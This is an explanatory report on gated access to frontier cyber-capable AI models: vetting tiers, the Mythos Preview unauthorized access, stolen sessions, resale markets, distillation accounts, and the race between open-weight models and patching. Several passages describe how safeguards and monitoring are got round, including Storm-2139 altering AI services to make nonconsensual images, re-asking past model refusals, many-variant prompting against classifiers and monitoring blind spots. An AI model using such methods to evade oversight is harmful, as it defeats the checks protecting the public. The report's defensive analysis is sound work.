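The federal rules behind such reviews are harder to determine. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* on 13 October that the government still had not published its framework under the June order. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the system is "voluntary" in name only because the government has shown that it will use export controls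 to remove a model.

Foreign researchers can qualify, at least when a friendly government supports them. In October the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit to which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised trusted access to their models, according to *Great Britain*, The St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the announcement. A scientist without that kind of government support has a much harder case to make.

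Later US measures did not settle who may use a model. On 29 September Trump signed a second order, 14434, which mainly tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), this order places no obligations on private parties. The accord that six technology companies signed the same day is voluntary, although the firm notes that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct.

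On 3 December the companies and the administration set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company should hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover the safety and behaviour of models. They give rejected applicants no right to an explanation and do not limit the government's power to intervene as it did in June.

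## How does gated AI access reach unapproved users, and what stops it?

Even when developers vet account holders, unapproved people can reach a hosted model through somebody else's account. An approved firm may let its customers use the model, a contractor may share access with friends, and criminals may steal or resell logins. Other people open thousands of accounts under false identities to copy a model's abilities. Developers limit this with rules about customers, seats and credentials, and by monitoring use. Monitoring works best if they can keep records of what users do.

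### Customers of approved firms

An approved security company with a hundred clients could share its access with all of them, even though none had been vetted. Anthropic therefore limits members of its Cyber Verification Program to internal use by default, which means work on their own code, products and infrastructure. Internal use also covers bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, provided the member isn't working for a client.

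A member needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. The table shows how the rules would apply to a testing firm that has Red Team Access, the tier that covers writing exploits, and has a hospital as a client:

| Arrangement | Example | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal use** | The firm attacks its own network to find weaknesses | The firm's tier already covers this |
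| **Managed service** | The firm's testers use Claude to test the hospital's patient portal, review the results and deliver a report | The firm needs separate approval, and the hospital may not prompt the model or see its raw output |
| **Constrained product** | The firm sells the hospital a program in which Claude sorts security alerts into a ranked list | The firm needs separate approval, which is available only for Defense Access with data retention turned on |
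| **Unconstrained product** | The firm sells a chat assistant that hospital staff can ask to test a system | Anthropic does not yet accept applications |

The firm's higher tier doesn't help it sell products, because Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access. The firm therefore can't sell the hospital an automated tool that writes exploits, even if the hospital has no way to instruct the model. If hospital staff want to direct the model themselves, the hospital has to apply. Similarly, users of other companies' platforms that run on Claude can get Defense Access or Red Team Access only by applying themselves.

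To get a managed service approved, a firm explains who operates the model and what customers receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and it may remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

These rules control who directs the model, but not what the client does with the results. A test report may include a working demonstration of a flaw, which the hospital could leak. A criminal could also pose as a client and hire an approved firm to attack somebody else's network. Anthropic would have no contact with that client, so it would depend on the firm to check who owned the network.

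Anthropic may also struggle to detect a firm that serves customers without permission, because a tester's prompts look much the same whether the network belongs to the firm or a client. The programme has had these tiers only since October 2026, so there has been little time to learn how firms behave under them.

### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-documented leak of a gated AI capability came through an outside contractor. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

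One member of the group that accessed Mythos without authorization had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group combined this person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the users gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. The group said it only wanted to test the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* offers another explanation, that they chose harmless tasks so Anthropic would not notice them. Both explanations could be true. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks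 but still had access.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", in a statement quoted by PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It said it had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. The details about the users and their websites, and the claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, come from documents that Bloomberg saw and from a person familiar with the matter.

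If Bloomberg's account is right, vetting the partner organisations more carefully would not have prevented the unapproved access, because it came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer estimating how many people could leak its model has to count its contractors as well as its customers. Judging by the reports, the incident was harmless mainly because the users chose harmless tasks.

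A developer can make this kind of sharing harder by requiring people to use the model only from devices and networks their employer controls. Anthropic now asks this of organisations with Red Team Access, and would have to apply the same rule to its vendors. Even then, a contractor could run a friend's requests on an approved laptop.

Monitoring for dangerous content would probably have missed this group, since a simple website isn't dangerous. Anthropic would have needed to notice signs that the wrong people were using the account, such as logins from unfamiliar places.

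### Stolen accounts

A thief can use exposed login credentials to get into an account without an insider's help. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. They altered the services to bypass the safeguards, then sold access with instructions for making forbidden content. The buyers often made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

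In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation, much as Fortra and its partners disrupted the servers behind illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. Some suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

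The seizure probably disrupted this group. Microsoft calls its legal action a powerful deterrent, but a quarrel among the group's members is weak evidence that other criminals gave up.

Stronger login checks can't stop every account theft. In August 2026 Anthropic locked some users out of their accounts after malware stole their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). When someone signs in to a website, the site gives their browser a small file called a session cookie so that they don't have to sign in again at every click. A thief who copies the cookie looks like a user who has already signed in, so two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, doesn't help.

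Anthropic signed the affected users out, which made the stolen cookies useless. It also removed their saved payment details and refunded unauthorised charges. Zorz reports that Anthropic warned users that signing them out did not remove the malware, which could steal their next session too.

Some thieves seem to use stolen accounts to supply other customers. The Ukrainian article *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* ("Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers") (Сизов, 2026) relays TechCrunch's interview with Grant de Swardt, an AI consultant in England. De Swardt saw his Claude usage rise from 45% to 55% of his allowance while he wasn't working. Anthropic investigated and told him that an outside service had probably used his account to process other people's requests, but it couldn't determine how the service had got in.

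De Swardt noticed the problem before Anthropic did because he knew he wasn't working at the time. Anthropic then suspended his account, which he said hurt his business. A suspension during an attack could do much more damage to a hospital's security team.

### Resold access

Services that sell cheap access to AI models are now common enough that security companies track them. Researchers at Okta, which makes login and identity software, found more than half a dozen advertised on criminal forums and messaging platforms, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). One, called Poison Claude, charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, and a similar service had nearly 970.

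Poison Claude claimed to get its cheap supply by exploiting promotional credits. Other sellers hijack accounts, a practice Kirk (2026) also reports for Okta in *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Buyers take risks too, because the operator can read every prompt sent through the service and, Okta warns, some sellers may secretly supply a weaker model than they advertise.

Poison Claude advertised models that anybody could buy from Anthropic, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so anyone who bought access through a reseller would face the same blocks as an ordinary customer. Reselling an account with Red Team Access would be far more dangerous, because Anthropic relaxes the classifiers for the account regardless of who is using it. People who could never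 get approval might pay well above the official price for such access, so an approved user would have much more to gain from selling it.

Tighter identity checks may also send more people to resellers. Anthropic has expanded its checks and restricted access from unsupported regions, including mainland China. According to IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens*, researchers and developers argue that these measures have encouraged a trade meant to get round them. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a market operating openly on sites such as Taobao and GitHub.

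Most of these buyers presumably want cheaper programming help. But sellers in this market gain experience in pooling accounts and taking payments, and they could use the same methods to sell approved accounts.

### Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

A company can also use false accounts for distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

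These accounts had ordinary access, and the companies wanted general skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. But Anthropic said that security research programmes, education accounts and startup accounts were among the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts, so it tightened its checks on all three.

The figures work out to roughly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily make that many, so a reviewer checking accounts one at a time might have found nothing odd. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts.

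Bans had a limited effect because the operators replaced the accounts they lost. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check its internal records. The three companies had not publicly responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

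ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic misread the resale networks, and that they mainly serve a much larger market than a few AI laboratories. If so, a network's size is a poor measure of how much distillation happens through it. Anthropic reported that one network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The dispute is mostly about how much traffic came from the laboratories, since a network of fraudulent accounts breaks Anthropic's terms whoever its customers are.

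Distillation would be an especially bad way for a gated capability to leak. The copy would have its own weights, so the developer could not switch it off by closing an account. Anthropic also argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

A limit on the number of users makes a large campaign harder to hide. An organisation with 75 approved users would need more than 200,000 exchanges per user to reach 16 million. Matching DeepSeek's 150,000 would take only 2,000 per user, which a team running automated agents could reach during normal work. It is unclear how many exchanges it would take to copy a skill such as writing exploits.

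### Which cases involved a gated capability?

| Case | What the outsiders reached | Was it gated? |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, 2026** | A model limited to selected organisations | Yes |
| **Storm-2139, 2024–25** | Commercial AI services, with the safeguards bypassed | No |
| **Stolen Claude sessions, 2026** | Ordinary users' accounts | No |
| **Poison Claude, 2026** | Models on general sale | No |
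| **Fraudulent accounts for distillation, 2026** | Models on general sale | No |

One public case is too few to show how often gated access leaks. There are far fewer gated accounts than ordinary ones, most are only months old, and an organisation that lost control of one might tell only the developer. Cases involving ordinary accounts are still relevant because an approved tester can have malware on a laptop or a dishonest colleague just as easily as any other customer.

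### Seats, credentials and devices

Anthropic sets stricter security requirements for the more dangerous tiers:

| Requirement | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved users** | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Login** | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor, with company accounts | The same, plus single sign-on |
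| **API keys in the developer console** | Keys must expire within seven days, and are banned from 15 December 2026 | Turned off | Turned off |
| **Devices** | No extra rule | Controlled by the organisation | Also centrally managed, with malware protection |
| **Staff and network** | No extra rule | Background checks and controls on outgoing traffic | The same |

An API key is a password that software uses to reach the model, and anyone who steals one can use it. If a key expires after seven days and is stolen at a random moment, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average. Expiry should hurt resellers, who need a steady supply of working accounts, but it is much less effective against someone planning a single attack, because an afternoon may be long enough to get a working exploit.

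Anthropic wants customers to replace long-lived keys with temporary credentials, which their software receives after proving its identity. This removes the key that an employee might leave in a public file, the kind of mistake Storm-2139 exploited. A thief who controls the customer's computer may still be able to request temporary credentials from it.

Seat limits reduce the number of people who could leak access, and administrators count towards them, but each organisation has its own limit. Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing into Specialized Access, and the project had grown to roughly 200 organisations. At 25 seats each, up to 5,000 people could have the least restricted settings. If one in a thousand of those 5,000 lost or lent a login each year, there would be five leaks a year.

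A seat limit also caps the number of accounts, not the number of people using them. Poison Claude served almost 900 users through a shared pool of accounts, and a dishonest approved user could pass on other people's requests in the same way. The rules on devices and outgoing traffic are meant to make this harder.

Anthropic can check some of these requirements itself. Its console shows how many seats an organisation is using and keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace's settings meet the requirements. Anthropic relies on the organisation to attest that it meets others, such as background checks. An honest but careless organisation could attest to a control that works badly.

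If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. This is faster than Microsoft's lawsuit, and it works even if Anthropic can't identify the person using the account. But Anthropic needs records to notice the activity.

### Monitoring and zero data retention

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so a developer that scans each request as it arrives and then deletes it can miss them. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If a classifier wrongly allows 1% of them and the results are independent, an attacker who sends 300 versions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. The version that got through may look harmless alone but very suspicious beside the 297 or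 so that the classifier blocked.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable models. Its staff can't read this data by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each review. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

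The human reviewers matter because classifiers flag some legitimate work and miss some attacks. A reviewer can clear an honest tester whose work looks alarming, or notice that several minor flags together suggest an attack.

Many businesses had previously used zero data retention, under which the developer keeps none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that retention was difficult for companies in regulated industries. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports under strict rules about who may see them. Security teams also have reason to worry, because a stored record of their work could list unfixed flaws.

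Anthropic requires data retention throughout the Cyber Verification Program, with one temporary exception. Organisations already permitted to use Fable or Mythos models with zero data retention may use the programme on the same terms, but only for internal work.

Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support it. Because of the exception, only Bedrock customers exempt from data retention can join the programme for now.

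Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer store the records in its own cloud account under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber weapons, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The system was not yet generally available, according to Anthropic's guidance on the Cyber Verification Program, updated on 6 October 2026.

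Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers will have to provide their own staff to review alerts. This may be an improvement for a large bank, because its security team knows which employees should be running attack simulations and when. A small company may have nobody to read alerts at the weekend.

The arrangement works well when an account is stolen, because an honest customer wants to know about the theft and can act on the warning. But if a criminal group gained approval through a front company, the warning would go to the criminals. Anthropic would need a way to act on serious flags without relying on the customer, and its announcement does not describe one.

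Detecting attacks spread over several companies could be another weak point. If each company's records stay in its own cloud, Anthropic's systems would have to compare signals from all of them to detect the pattern that revealed the distillation campaigns.

OpenAI has proposed a slightly different compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers. OpenAI would therefore learn of possible misuse even if the customer wanted to hide it, but would have little evidence to tell an attack from an authorised test.

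### After an output leaves the system

Even complete logs cover only what happens while someone is using the model. If a tester at an approved firm asks for an exploit and gets one, the log records the request, the answer and the account. The entry is the same whether the tester uses the exploit to check a client's repair, sells it, or has it stolen with a laptop. If the model itself runs an attack, the developer may see the commands it sends, but won't see the same code run later on another machine.

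The records may also be gone by the time investigators need them. If a victim discovers a break-in two months after an approved user obtained the exploit, Anthropic will normally have deleted the conversation, unless its systems flagged it at the time. Keeping records longer would help investigators trace an exploit to its source, but it would increase the damage if someone stole the records.

Lists of vulnerabilities can do harm in the same way. Help Net Security reported that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Someone who stole a report of an unrepaired flaw from a company's files would not need an Anthropic account, and the theft would not appear in Anthropic's logs.

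## How much protection remains if some access leaks or rivals catch up?

A gate can still be useful after a leak if the developer can close the leak, or if defenders have already repaired the weaknesses an attacker would use. It loses most of its value once a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Recent estimates suggest this takes roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders have used the time to find many flaws, but there is little public evidence on how many they have fixed.

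### The chance of at least one leak

Project Glasswing grew to roughly 200 partner organisations. If each has the same independent chance *q* of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^200. Nobody has published a real value for *q*, so the table uses hypothetical ones and assumes the risk stays constant over time.

| Yearly chance that one organisation leaks | At least one leak in six months | In one year | In three years |
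|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| **0.5%** | 39% | 63% | 95% |

The six-month figures may be the most relevant. If a comparable model will be free to download in six months, the gate doesn't have to hold for much longer than that.

But organisations that share suppliers or software can leak together. In the extreme case, all 200 organisations depend on one contractor and can leak only through it. If *q* is 0.5%, the chance of any leak is also 0.5%, but one failure exposes all 200. A contractor can also add to the organisations' existing risk. If *q* is 0.1% and a contractor has a separate 5% chance of causing a leak, the yearly chance of any leak rises from 18% to 22%. This risk is realistic, since the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview reportedly used a contractor's access.

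Some organisations are also much more careless than others. Suppose 190 organisations each have a 0.1% risk of a leak in a given year, and another ten each have a 5% risk. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 50%. Removing half of the careful organisations would reduce it to 46%, while removing the ten careless ones would reduce it to 17%. A developer would therefore do better to identify the most careless organisations than to shorten the list indiscriminately.

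### Leaks that a developer can and cannot reverse

The formula counts every leak equally, but a developer can stop some of them and not others:

| What leaks | Can the developer stop further use? | How long does the danger last? |
|---|---|---|
| **An approved account** | Yes, once it notices | Until the account closes, apart from any outputs the user has saved |
| **Model weights** | No | As long as somebody keeps a copy and the capability is still dangerous |
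| **An exploit** | No, but the software's maker can repair the flaw | Until users install the repair |
| **Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen** | No | Indefinitely, though the holder still needs materials and skill |

The 200 organisations mainly add to the risk of account leaks. They use Mythos through Anthropic's service or one of three cloud platforms, so they never hold the weights. The number of companies that could lose the weights is presumably closer to four than to 200. Approving another hospital or bank therefore makes account misuse more likely but barely changes the risk of a weight leak, which would be irreversible.

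In cybersecurity, one harmful output is rarely enough for a large attack. In November 2026 the research firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in software that runs Java programs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that attackers would need a custom setup for every target, and that Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon. An attacker who must keep adapting an exploit needs the model for longer, so closing their account can interrupt the campaign. An exploit that works immediately against a power company's control system would be an exception.

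Correct instructions for making a pathogen would still work after the user's account was closed. Most people couldn't follow them because they lack a laboratory and practical experience. But a skilled group stuck on one step might need only one answer, and the pathogen could then spread from person to person without further help from the model.

With 200 organisations and a *q* of 0.5%, a developer should expect an average of one leak a year. If it closed each leaked account after two weeks, outsiders would have about two weeks of access a year. That may be tolerable for a cyber model if most victims can recover. For a biology model that could supply the missing step in making a pathogen, the 63% chance of at least one leak in a given year is more worrying than the total time outsiders have access.

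### How far behind are open-weight models?

A gate also stops working if people can get the same capability elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how the rival releases its model. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. But OpenAI kept GPT‑5.5 on its own servers behind classifiers, so attackers had another model to try to jailbreak but could not run their own copy without safeguards.

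Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are a greater threat to the gate. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using the organization's Capabilities Index, which combines measures of capability into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly less than the closed Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Each of these scores has an uncertainty range more than 10 points wide, so the lag for any one model is quite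 uncertain.

A general index can also miss differences in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM‑5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company.

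The gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The models' safeguards barely hindered testing. DeepSeek V4‑Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Newer estimates of the lag are similar. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares GLM‑5.3, the successor to GLM‑5.2, with closed models on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated a 5.7-month lag from 291 offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

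| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Edwards and Emberson, May 2026** | General capability | 4 months |
| **Lyptus Research, 2026** | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| **AISI, July 2026** | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| **Lee and Barry, October 2026** | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

How far rivals appear to have caught up can depend on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reported that GLM‑5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol. But CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, and Z.ai had specifically trained the model by letting it practise cyber tasks. GLM‑5.3 trailed both of those closed models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits.

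Z.ai also gated GLM‑5.3, but only temporarily. It shared the model with selected security partners and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn some software makers, but probably not enough for many of them to act on the warning.

If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. But none of these estimates shows when that will happen, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a large jump. In June, Anthropic expected similar capabilities to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

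As of late October, closed models still had a practical lead. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a test involving a serious flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use. Frontier models adapted an exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models Hacktron tried failed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

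Anthropic presented Glasswing as an attempt to use Mythos for defence before similar capabilities spread. According to CNA, a limited number of surveyed partners reported a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That may be right, but partners with impressive results could have been more likely to respond, in which case the others found less.

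Anthropic found another 5,500 vulnerabilities by scanning open-source software between April and October. Help Net Security reported that people had rated more than 33,000 of the combined findings high or critical, but did not report how many vulnerabilities had been fixed.

The clearest public count of repairs covers only open-source software and dates from 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Glasswing began. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects:

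| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| **Possible vulnerabilities the model reported** | 23,019 |
| **Those the model rated high or critical** | 6,202 |
| **Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic** | 1,752 |
| **Real vulnerabilities among those checked** | 1,587 |
| **Confirmed as high or critical** | 1,094 |
| **High or critical vulnerabilities reported to maintainers** | 530 |
| **Patched** | 75 |

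Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. (The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the maintainers preferred this.) Anthropic noted that many reports were recent and that it may have missed unannounced patches. But it also acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

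Companies that control their own code moved faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a public model. This suggests that having staff to make repairs can matter as much as having the most capable model.

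In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's tests give some reason to doubt that last claim, but his complaint about the data is fair. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so its dates did not show when each finding became public. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding bugs.

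In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of Claude credits, which may help maintainers write patches but won't pay anyone to review them.

### Does a head start favour defenders?

The case for early access is that a defender can repair a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. Software makers can also use the models to catch bugs before release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla had previously thought eliminating exploits was unrealistic, so it had tried to make them too expensive for most attackers.

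Fixing a flaw early helps most if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where a second researcher independently found a security bug that AI tools had already identified. Attackers with similar tools will presumably find some of the same bugs.

But the number of vulnerabilities Glasswing found is a poor measure of how many attacks it prevented, because most vulnerabilities are never useful to attackers. Hackaday, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the public catalogue gained roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, of which only about 200 reached the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 270 of Glasswing's 129,000 findings. This estimate is rough, because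 the agency doesn't learn of every attack and AI may make more flaws worth exploiting.

The main argument against relying on a head start is that repairs are slow. By convention, researchers keep a new vulnerability private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if the software's maker finishes one sooner. If the maker takes the full 90 days to release a patch and users take another 45 to install it, the process takes 135 days, longer than a four-month lead but shorter than a six-month one. If the maker needs only two weeks, the total falls to 59 days. Partners who joined Glasswing in June also had eight weeks less than the original members, and organisations outside the programme had no head start with Mythos.

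Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM‑5.3 could do this with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model's weights are free to download, so no developer can block such requests. A defender who publishes a fix without delivering it quickly may therefore leave users worse off for a while.

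Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported a November finding by Google that at least one attack operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into an attack. Slow patching by users can be a problem even without AI. Plex, which makes media server software, fixed four flaws in early August, yet in October the US agency added them to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders can use them too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In a blog post about GLM‑5.3 Flash, another open-weight model,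 the developer jyn argued that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time. Jyn thinks frontier models can find and fix the flaws in the time left, but expects it will be hard to get the fixes onto people's computers.

Papadatos and jyn are probably right about hospitals and other organisations that update slowly. Delangue's argument works better for browser makers and cloud companies, which can push updates directly to most of their users. Early access therefore probably gave these companies a real advantage and the slower organisations a much smaller one.

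The attacks of autumn 2026 don't settle the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. In October researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports of overworked emergency responders but thought this looked like "the system working", since more people were trying to repair the internet. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that attackers are, or both.

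### Why biology has no quick repair

Nobody can update the human immune system the way a software company patches a flaw on millions of computers. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID‑19 in January 2020, and British and American regulators first authorised vaccines against it that December. That was exceptionally fast, but manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to persuade people to take them.

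Researchers with early access to a biology model could use it to design vaccines, treatments or tests, but the laboratory work and trials that follow could easily take longer than their lead. They also couldn't scan for every weakness in human immunity and fix it in advance, as Mozilla can with its own code.

DNA screening is perhaps the closest thing to a patch. If a biosecurity researcher used a restricted model to identify a new hazardous sequence, suppliers could add it to their screening tools fairly quickly. But this wouldn't help with orders that suppliers don't screen.

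It is also unclear how long a gate could delay misuse in biology. AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable public estimate for biology. For some specialised tools there may be no lead, because their weights are already free to download. Where a closed model does have a dangerous ability that open models lack, the gate's main benefit is the delay itself. Fewer people can misuse that ability during each month without a leak, even if defenders have no repair ready by the end of it.
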